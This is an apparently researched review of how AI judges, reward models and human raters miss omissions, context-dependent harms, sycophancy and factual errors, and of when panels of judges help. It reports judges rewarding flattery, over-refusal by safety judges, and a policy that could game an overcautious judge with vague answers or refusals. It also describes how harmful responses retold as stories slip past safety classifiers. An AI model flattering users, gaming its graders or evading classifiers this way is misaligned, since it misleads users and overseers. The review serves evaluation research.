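These rates come from notes with one planted gap. Fox and colleagues also ran the same methods on 261 real notes by three commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them and found no fault in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others. At those rates, only half of its flags in the example above would be right. The true share may be higher, because some of the 174 notes probably have omissions that the panel missed.

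The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Lowering its threshold so that only scores below 8 counted as flags reduced these rates to 32.2% and 5.2%. A developer who uses this method would have to set the threshold using notes from their own system. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them it named the omission that the panel had verified, according to a rough word-matching test.

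### Why judges can reward completeness and still miss omissions

These results seem to conflict with earlier ones, in which judges' completeness ratings closely tracked their overall verdicts and Claude nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

This is partly because Claude saw the two answers side by side, so it could read the passage missing from one in the other. A truncated answer may also stop abruptly. By contrast, Fox and colleagues' judges saw one note at a time, and the notes still read naturally after the edit.

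Judges can also have a different idea of what a complete answer needs. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important. The models used a three-point scale, a more detailed five-point scale and a checklist for each question. Results were measured by AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as less complete than a randomly chosen complete one. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing.

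When an AI judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission only 24.6% of the time. In 30.2% of cases their reasons were entirely different. One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that it did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's objection was that it did not list warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who revised the answer to address the judge's objection would make it longer without adding the clinician's warning.

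The same pattern appeared when the judge and the clinician disagreed. When the judge objected to an answer the clinician accepted, it was usually because of a gap the clinician considered unimportant. When the judge accepted an answer the clinician called incomplete, it usually hadn't mentioned the missing information. GPT-5 Mini sorted the reasons into these categories, so the exact percentages depend on another model's classifications.

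This suggests that judges respond to how much an answer appears to cover. A cake recipe with storage tips, substitutions and serving ideas looks more complete than a plain list of ingredients and steps, even if only the list includes the baking powder. The earlier finding that judges usually choose the slightly longer of two summaries is consistent with this. A summary that replaced one essential point with two minor ones would be longer and could win for that reason.

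Giving the judges graded examples and telling them to search for missing information had mixed effects. On the three-point scale, the share of missed cases in which the judge was unaware of the omission fell from 77.0% to 49.9%. But the share in which it noticed the omission and dismissed it as minor rose by 27.3 points, so some failures to notice omissions had become failures to give them enough weight. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that the examples merely made judges flag more answers. This fits the results for GPT-5 Mini on HealthBench, the larger of the two datasets, where its AUC on this scale fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Llama 3.3 70B's AUC there rose from 0.53 to 0.63, which is still too low to be useful.

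### A contrary result from mental health

Fox and colleagues acknowledge one study with a contrary result. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on chatbots' replies about mental health and found a higher F1 for detecting omissions than for detecting invented facts.

However, F1 depends on how common each problem is. In the public dataset, 511 of 994 replies had an omission and 243 had an invented fact. An evaluator that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 0.68 for omissions and 0.39 for invented facts without detecting anything. Paired discrimination does not have this problem, because a judge that gives every response the same score always gets 0.5.

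One existing detection method, SAC3, found 16% of the omissions and none of the invented facts. Recall doesn't depend on how common a problem is, so prevalence doesn't explain everything, although a method with such low recall is of little use for either problem. The classifiers that Hussain and colleagues trained did worse on omissions than on invented facts, with F1 scores of 0.59–0.64 compared with 0.72–0.85.

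Whether a judge notices an omission may also depend on what is missing. In one example, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the reply suggests talking to a friend but gives no crisis line. Every good reply to such a message should include one, so a judge can know to look for it without a source. A judge would need the source to know that a particular patient mentioned an allergy to clindamycin.

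### Omissions outside medicine

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness with lists that software can check exactly. Each model received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.932 when asked about each word separately, but 0.673 when asked to list all the words that fit. With reasoning, its F1 for listing rose to 0.976, probably because it could check the words one by one. Separate verdicts and extra reasoning also helped with the medical notes.

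Models also reviewed lists with planted mistakes, and they caught extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. On the word lists, their detection rate exceeded their false alarm rate on correct lists by 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 points for missing ones, and the 9-point difference could be chance. Finding a missing word is harder because the reviewer has to work out the list for itself instead of checking the words already there.

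Fact-by-fact checking has the same limit, because someone has to write the list of facts. The facts can come from a source such as a transcript or an original recipe, but many requests come without one. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, for every word with a given meaning, it produced only 58% of those in a standard lexical database. So a checklist that a model writes from memory may leave out the same item as the response it is meant to check.

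Answers about scientific papers can have gaps that only a specialist would recognise. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess a model's answers about their own papers. One question was how engineers had tested an array of microphones before deploying it. The expert called the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it omitted the main test, which had taught the engineers most of what they learned about improving the array. A model developer also noticed that something crucial was missing, but only the expert saw that the answer got the order of the tests wrong. The study did not test AI judges, but one that saw only the answer would have had little reason to suspect a gap.

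A one-sided answer also leaves out the arguments on the other side. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness partly addresses this by asking the grader whether each answer acknowledges other points of view. This gives the grader something definite to look for, but it does not specify which arguments a fair answer needs, so an answer could meet the criterion with a weak objection and omit the strongest one.

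## Which harms do evaluators miss?

Harms are harder for judges to recognise when they depend on the user's circumstances, on expert knowledge or on what happens when someone follows the advice. For example, a walnut cake recipe is safe for most people but dangerous for someone with a nut allergy, and a judge that sees only the recipe can't tell who asked for it. Overt harms, such as threats or instructions for an attack, are easier to recognise because the wording reveals them. Cao and colleagues' judges agreed on which response was more harmful about 92% of the time.

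### Violence and regulated advice

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared judges on both kinds of harm. They used 56 requests about violence, extremism and other crimes, and 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as credit, hiring and visas. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses. The researchers then used Google Translate to make versions in French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

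Six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about each response, without a reference answer. The researchers measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the English responses, alpha and the raw percentage of agreement were:

| Question | Regulated advice | Violence |
|---|---|---|
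| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |

In the other five languages, alpha for safety ranged from −0.04 to −0.01 on regulated advice and from 0.42 to 0.61 on violence.

Alpha can fall below zero even when judges agree on 74% of verdicts. Suppose five judges call every response safe and a sixth calls 80% of them unsafe. Any two judges then agree 73% of the time on average, but alpha is −0.15, because no two judges ever call the same response unsafe. Similarly, in the real data, Haiku called most of the regulated advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not give it, while the other five judges called nearly all of it safe.

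The study has no expert labels to show which judges were right. However, the judges' instructions listed advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance could do damage, as an example of unsafe content. By that standard, Haiku's verdict is well supported and the other five judges underweighted the risk. A developer who wants a model to answer ordinary questions about credit might still prefer the other five judges' verdicts.

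The gap between the two kinds of harm may also be smaller than it looks. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or replied with standard disclaimers. Much of the agreement on violence therefore comes from recognizing that a refusal is safe, which is easier than spotting a harmful answer.

In one case, a user described the finances of a single mother in Nairobi and asked for her credit score range. The response was a single sentence predicting a score between 700 and 750. Gemini called the English version safe. It called the Hindi translation unsafe, because the response gave a definite answer in a regulated field with no explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the verdict on the Hindi version. (A standard disclaimer might have satisfied the judge without making the estimate any more reliable.)

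Gemini described the problem in Hindi, so it could evidently detect it. In several other cases it mentioned a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the response as safe. These look like weighting failures, although in English Gemini may have failed to detect the missing disclaimer, much as judges of medical notes miss omissions.

### Overt harm in the form of a story

Even when the harmful content is in the response, a change of style can hide it from a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four models trained specifically to classify harmful text. Another language model retold each of 100 responses, half of them harmful, as a story. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels then relabelled the stories, and every label matched the original.

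| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: story | Safe responses flagged: original | Safe responses flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The first three judges became more lenient towards both harmful and safe responses, while LLaMA Guard became slightly stricter. Two points in the table represent one response, so LLaMA Guard's change is too small to mean much, but HarmBench missed 12 more harmful responses out of 50. Rewriting the responses as bullet points hardly affected any of the four judges. These are small models from 2024, so the test doesn't show how well strong general-purpose judges would do.

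### Advice that is unsafe for one user

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a judge's safety scores depend on knowing who asked. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and personal finance. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users, with details such as income, debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then scored each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for one of the profiled users.

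Without a user profile, the judge scored the responses about 5, or "safe". When the profile described a highly vulnerable user, it scored the same responses about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability it scored them 5 to 6, so having a profile did not by itself make the judge stricter. The score without a profile seems to reflect safety for an average user, so it overstates how safe the responses are for highly vulnerable users.

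The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check o3's scores against expert ratings. A profile that lists many risks could lead a judge to score a response lower regardless of its content.

Users could supply some of this context themselves. The researchers added up to five personal details to the questions, either those users said they would be most likely to mention or those professionals considered most relevant. The responses improved, but neither set of details fully closed the gap between the two kinds of score.

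Real conversations show a similar effect. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored 5,657 health conversations from 427 ChatGPT users in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, with and without the health history they had revealed in earlier chats. The share of high-risk conversations was 1.35 to 1.64 times as high with the history. The sample included only people who had already disclosed something relevant, so these users were not typical. In India, their conversations were riskier than average even without the history.

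In both studies, the evaluator failed to detect some harms without the profile, just as fact-checking judges miss errors without the source.

### New information and new definitions

Giving a judge information helps only if the judge uses it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained specifically for safety classification. The judges mostly classified users' requests, but the researchers report consistent results for responses.

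One set of 194 English requests used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, around when many of the judges' training data ended. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. In a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, and the judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of the requests. They probably knew most of the terms already, so keeping the same verdict is not necessarily a fault. Unrelated explanations rarely made the judges less accurate.

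The judges adapted much less well when the definition of safety changed. The original definition covered five categories, such as self-harm and sexual content, and allowed neutral information about most of them. In one variant, all content about self-harm counted as safe and all sexual content counted as unsafe. In a stricter variant, any mention of the five categories counted as unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm. On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under these variants, but only about 5% did.

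The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the original one, so they were probably relying on standards learned in training in both cases. A test that used only the original definition would not have revealed this.

Alloula and colleagues then gave the judges the same definitions without the word "safety", asking them to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2". This more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed with the definition. The judges could therefore largely apply the new rules, but gave them too little weight when the task was about safety.

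More changes did not always mean better verdicts. Under the first variant, the neutral labels raised balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests from 57.5% to 68.1%, but under the stricter variant they lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing.

In another test, the definition made ball sports unsafe and everything else safe. Most judges applied this rule almost perfectly to texts about sports and other harmless topics. The multilingual requests never mention sport, so they all counted as safe under the rule, including the harmful ones. Most judges followed the rule on these requests too, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model, got 15–45% of the verdicts wrong.

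Many developers would welcome a judge that still flags harmful requests under such a rule. But the same rigidity is a problem for a newspaper that needs accurate descriptions of violence, or for a service in a country with stricter rules about alcohol. If either trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the reward will partly reflect the standards of the company that built the judge.

### Flattery and agreement with mistakes

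A sycophantic response can harm a user even if it contains no alarming words. If someone plans to stop a medicine because they feel better, a warm reply that praises their decision may be more dangerous than a rude one.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) tested evaluators on matched pairs of responses to 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A model rewrote each response to be more flattering and agreeable, and the rewrite was meant to change nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

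Four reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices on individual pairs often differed from people's. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model can learn from biased preference data to reward agreement for its own sake.

These results could mean that judges fail to detect flattery or that they detect it and reward it. Judges asked to look for sycophancy usually find it, which favours the second explanation. *FIGS* (2026) had a recent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, score conversations for sycophancy. The model agreed with human labels at 0.75 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, while people agreed with each other at 0.60. On a separate test set the model's agreement was 0.63, so its advantage over people may be small.

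*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that four LLM evaluators gave steadily higher sycophancy ratings to responses written at five increasing levels of validation. The top level was deliberately extreme, which makes the task easier than grading ordinary replies. *PersistBench* (2026) compared a judge's labels with human labels on 50 responses. Its published rates imply that the judge missed 6 of the 31 sycophantic responses and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19.

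The tests with direct questions mostly used different models and texts from the matched pairs, so their results are only roughly comparable. The most likely explanation is still a weighting failure, or a specification failure if the instructions ask only which response is better.

Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so a judge also has to know the facts. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader that first checks whether the user's claim is valid and then classifies how the response treats it. The grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples (92%). Three of the paper's authors wrote the labels and discussed their disagreements before finalising them, which probably made the labels more consistent than independent labels would be.

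Criteria can also reward sycophancy by accident, in which case a grader that applies them correctly will favour harmful agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

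The researchers trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 values and, separately, on rubrics for the opposite of each value. The models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to express the opposites. The difference is modest, even though the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

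### Safe answers that judges flag

The same vigilance can lead a judge to flag harmless answers. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a model answered a question about camels by saying that their humps mainly store fat and that the belief that they hold water is a misconception. DeepSeek and Gemini labeled the answer correct and not sycophantic. GPT-4o mini labeled it correct and sycophantic, which is contradictory because the answer rejects the false belief. The mention of the misconception may have triggered the second label. GPT-4o mini gave both labels to 11.6% of the answers to factual questions, while the other two judges almost never did.

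Judges also disagree about what counts as sycophantic. On one set of responses, DeepSeek labelled 6.67% sycophantic, while GPT-4o mini labelled 35.30%. Many of these responses were noncommittal, and a judge can treat a failure to correct the user as either neutral or partial agreement. The judges mostly agreed on how sycophancy changed between experimental conditions, so one judge's comparisons between conditions are more reliable than its absolute rates.

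Medical evaluators can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a clinical safety judge with physicians on 120 answers. A majority of physicians called 6.7% of the answers unsafe, while the judge called 44% unsafe. The judge caught every answer the physicians considered unsafe, but only 15% of its flags were correct. It also caught every unsafe answer in a second set, though there were only six to eight of them.

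Such a judge could help decide which answers a physician should review. Using it as a source of rewards could do harm, because it would penalise many good answers. A policy could avoid the penalties by giving vague answers or refusing to answer, which may also leave patients without advice they need.

### Two errors in one score

Overall accuracy would give a misleading picture of this judge. The percentages imply that 8 of the 120 answers were unsafe and that the judge flagged about 53. The table compares it with an imaginary judge that calls everything safe:

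| Judge | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety judge | 0 of 8 | about 45 of 112 | 63% |
| Imaginary judge that calls everything safe | 8 of 8 | 0 of 112 | 93% |

An imaginary judge that never catches a dangerous answer looks much better when measured by accuracy alone. A model's average safety score also hides the judge's mistakes. If a judge misses ten unsafe answers and wrongly flags ten safe ones, the reported share of unsafe answers is exactly right, even though the judge got twenty answers wrong.

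Counting only the harms that a judge catches misleads in the opposite way. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six judges on agents (models that carry out tasks with software) that retrieved patients' records and ordered medicines and tests. Ghafouri copied correct runs and planted one error in each copy, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. The judges saw either the final answer alone or progressively more of the run.

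The second column below covers errors that did not change the final answer. It shows the share of faulty runs a judge flagged minus the share of correct runs it flagged, so a judge that can't tell the two apart scores zero.

| What the judge saw | Difference in flag rates | Correct runs flagged | Most dangerous errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.01 | 56% | 11% |
| Final answer and the agent's actions | 0.49 | 44% | 0% |
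| The full run, with data from the records and the agent's reasoning | 0.80 | 8% | 8% |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 89% of the runs with the most dangerous errors, but they must have done so for other reasons, because these errors left the final answer unchanged. A developer who compared judges only by how many dangerous errors they missed would choose the ones that saw the actions but not the records, even though those judges also flagged 44% of the correct runs. The figures for the most dangerous errors are based on only 12 planted errors, and clinicians did not review the severity ratings.

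Some harms don't appear in a safety score because the score measures something else. In *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), a Gemini judge rated 8,830 responses for sycophancy and for whether the model refused the request. A pass-or-fail verdict based on refusal explained only 29% of the variation in the same judge's sycophancy ratings. Many of the prompts asked for praise or agreement rather than help with a harmful act, so there was nothing to refuse, and passing or failing the refusal test wouldn't show whether the model had told the user the truth. The paper's human ratings are weak evidence because the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person from the same circle, but the 29% figure doesn't depend on them.

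## Do people, stronger models or panels of models share these blind spots?

A developer who doesn't trust a single AI judge can use people, a stronger model or a panel of models instead, but these may have blind spots of their own. People also miss many factual errors, although they seem to handle hedges and omissions better than AI judges do.

### What people miss

Untrained raters can be worse than models at noticing false statements. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways that differed in length, factual errors and quality of English, then edited the answers that didn't follow instructions. The major errors could be blatant. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga.

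The judges were 377 crowd workers, GPT-4, Claude-1, and 20 people whom the paper calls experts because they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. All of them compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, in which a lead of R points predicts a win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−R/400)). The ratings predict that a full-length answer with about three major factual errors would beat these alternatives at the following rates, with ties counted as half:

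| Alternative | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, same length | 41% | 17% | 3% | 12% |
| Correct answer, half as long | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| No factual errors but bad grammar, same length | 51% | 22% | 63% | 61% |

Crowd workers barely distinguished the false answer from any of the three answers it was compared with. Both models usually preferred a correct answer in good English to the false one, but they preferred the false one to a correct answer in bad English. The experts made the better choice in all three comparisons. Their ratings probably understate how strong their preferences were, because they judged only 200 pairs and every rating starts from the same value.

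When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, its ratings implied that the ungrammatical answer would beat the false one 78% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore often tell which answer was more accurate, but it preferred the false one overall because it gave accuracy too little weight. Its written explanations support this, since it sometimes noted major errors in an answer and still preferred that answer to a short correct one. Crowd workers, however, did no better when asked only about accuracy. They rated short answers with major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963, which suggests that they failed to detect the errors.

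GPT-4 and Claude-1 are long obsolete, so the table is weak evidence about current judges. It is better evidence about people, because they have not changed much since 2023. However, the crowd workers may have had little reason to look anything up.

### Confident wording and human raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what people's overall ratings leave out. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less.

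The method may explain part of that low weight. One group of people marked the errors and another gave the ratings, so an error that only the first group noticed would look underweighted. Agreement was also lower on factual errors than on refusals (0.64 compared with 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and noisy error marks make the estimated penalty smaller.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. To estimate the true error rates, they carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowd workers found too few factual errors overall and missed more in the authoritative answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims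 that could be wrong.

Human raters also show a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues gave raters some answers that the same model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters still marked them as factually wrong more often. Asking people to rate qualities separately therefore doesn't guarantee that they judge them separately, and the same was true of the judges on Arena-Hard-Auto.

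### Where people do better

In EMBER, hedges misled some model judges but hardly affected people. This seems to conflict with the effect of tone in the second experiment, but the different tasks likely explain it. EMBER's graders marked answers to factual questions, while Hosking and colleagues' raters had to find errors in longer texts and may have relied more on tone because checking took more effort.

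Physicians don't seem to share judges' particular weakness with omissions. In the earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though both rates could be low. That study used different notes from Fox and colleagues' own tests, so comparing the results doesn't show how many more omissions a physician would catch than a judge.

Clinicians leave things out when they write notes. When models audited clinicians' notes from one set of practice consultations, 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies they found were missing facts. A clinician may therefore be more useful for reviewing a note than for writing the reference note that a judge compares others with.

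### Do evaluators inherit their preferences from people?

Reward models learn directly from preference labels, so they can learn to overlook what raters overlook. If crowd workers choose a confident answer because they missed its errors, the label records only that they preferred it, not that they would have chosen differently after checking the facts.

Training can also turn a slight human preference into a strong one, which may explain the OpenAssistant reward model's large penalty for hedges. Hosking and colleagues found possible evidence of the same effect in Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data. It was more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

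But human ratings can't explain all of the evaluators' errors. GPT-4 penalised bad grammar far more than either group of people in Wu and Aji's study. Judges also preferred flattering answers much more often than people did in the matched pairs described earlier. Hiring more careful raters would probably remove some of the errors that evaluators inherit from people, but developers would still have to test for preferences that the raters don't share.

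### Would a stronger model do better?

Stronger models should help most where a judge can work out the right answer or check it against a source. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's advantage over a much cheaper judge was several times larger when both had the source. Research proposals are harder to judge because the evidence that would show which one is better usually doesn't exist yet.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

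The team built the benchmark in several steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Four researchers, from a pool of ten, scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The team kept pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

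To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The 77% applies to unusually clear cases. Before any discussion or filtering by confidence, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time.

A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. If 19 models all guessed, the best could score close to 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing.

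The models erred partly by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question. Under the rubric, which researchers and models shared, neither was supposed to focus on this. Yet when two proposals addressed the same question, the models' explanations relied on it in 42% of cases. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, although this test had only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

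Showing models examples of researchers' past preferences helped some but not others. Models given these examples often used crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

Kimi K3 was right on 93.5% of Cao and colleagues' JudgeBench pairs, which use checkable tasks, but did no better than guessing on TASTE. A high score on checkable tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a test like TASTE.

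TASTE measures agreement with ten researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures a related skill by results. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and another agent carries them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' results while using less computation for experiments, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two results are compatible, because designing experiments and learning from their outcomes is different from judging a finished proposal. Together, they suggest that poor agreement with experts' preferences is weak evidence of poor research ability in general.

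A judge can also fail by being too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on the soundness of research proposals with experts' ratings. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B correctly identified every proposal that experts rated highly sound, but only 5.4% of those they rated low. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of weak proposals it caught to 55.6%, but lowered the share of sound ones it recognised to 74.4%. The model could evidently spot more of the weak proposals than its first verdicts suggested.

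### When does a panel help?

A panel usually follows the majority. Suppose three judges compare recipes, and each is wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely, the majority is wrong only when two or three judges happen to err together. With e as each judge's error rate, the probability is:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.008 = 10.4%

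If three judges are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote nearly halves the error rate, to 10.4%. Suppose instead that in 10% of cases, all three judges choose a polished recipe with the wrong oven temperature over an untidy one with the right temperature. If each judge is still wrong in 20% of cases overall and makes its other errors independently, the majority is wrong in 13.1% of cases, because the vote can correct only errors that the judges don't share.

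| Share of all cases that fool every judge | One judge wrong | Majority wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 13% | 14% |
| 15% | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last column matters to developers who accept unanimous verdicts without review and send only split votes to a person. This works well when the judges' errors are independent, because almost all unanimous verdicts are then right. If 10% of cases fool every judge, about one unanimous verdict in seven is wrong.

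Adding more judges doesn't remove the blind spots they share. A majority vote of seven judges would be wrong about 3% of the time if their errors were independent, but at least 10% of the time if all seven are wrong in the same 10% of cases.

A majority vote among judges can make a blind spot worse. If each judge picks the wrong answer 60% of the time on one type of comparison, the majority of three judges with independent errors will pick it 65% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude-1 were in roughly this position when they compared answers containing major factual errors with answers containing bad grammar. A panel of similar judges would have preferred the false answer a little more often than either model did alone.

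### How similar are models' mistakes?

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both usually right, so raw agreement can't show whether they share errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

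Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A k of 0 means they agree no more often than they would with independent errors.

Their own measure, CAPA, has the same form, but it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. If one model gives an option 49% and another gives it 51%, CAPA therefore counts them as similar, even though their top choices differ.

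Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without reference answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure the models' accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and the judge's score. The more similar models might also have been better, so the researchers controlled for accuracy and still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

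In one of their examples, this reversed a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

If a judge and a related model have learned the same false belief, the judge will mark it as correct when the other model writes it, even if the judge does not recognise or favour that model. This shared failure to detect errors resembles the earlier finding that judges tend to accept their own wrong answers when they have no reference answer.

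Earlier research that Goel and colleagues cite found that judges favour their own responses, a bias called self-preference. Leaderboards that use a model as the judge often leave that model out of the ranking to avoid this problem. The results for similar models suggest that leaving out the judge is not enough, because models like it can still gain an advantage.

If a panel includes only the strongest models, their errors may also be more alike. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Their evidence predates the models of 2026, so it is uncertain whether the trend has continued. Developers can use questions with known answers to measure how often a panel's models make the same mistakes before relying on its vote.

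### Building a more varied panel

Asking one model repeatedly gives the least variety, which helps explain why Fox and colleagues' judges gained so little from it. Using different models doesn't guarantee variety either. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, but neither agreed with the experts or the crowd workers above 0.14, partly because people declared ties more often.

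Independent errors help a panel only if each member is reasonably accurate. The crowd workers' ratings imply that they would choose a correct answer over an equally long one with major errors 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts. Three crowd workers with independent errors would reach 64%. Matching one expert would take about 25 such workers, and more in practice because many would miss the same plausible falsehoods.

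The information each judge has may matter more than the number of votes. If only one of three judges has the source document, it may be the only one able to catch a misquotation, and a majority vote would then overrule that judge. A developer could instead let any well-supported objection trigger a closer check, as Fox and colleagues did when they flagged a note for a single missing critical fact. This would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

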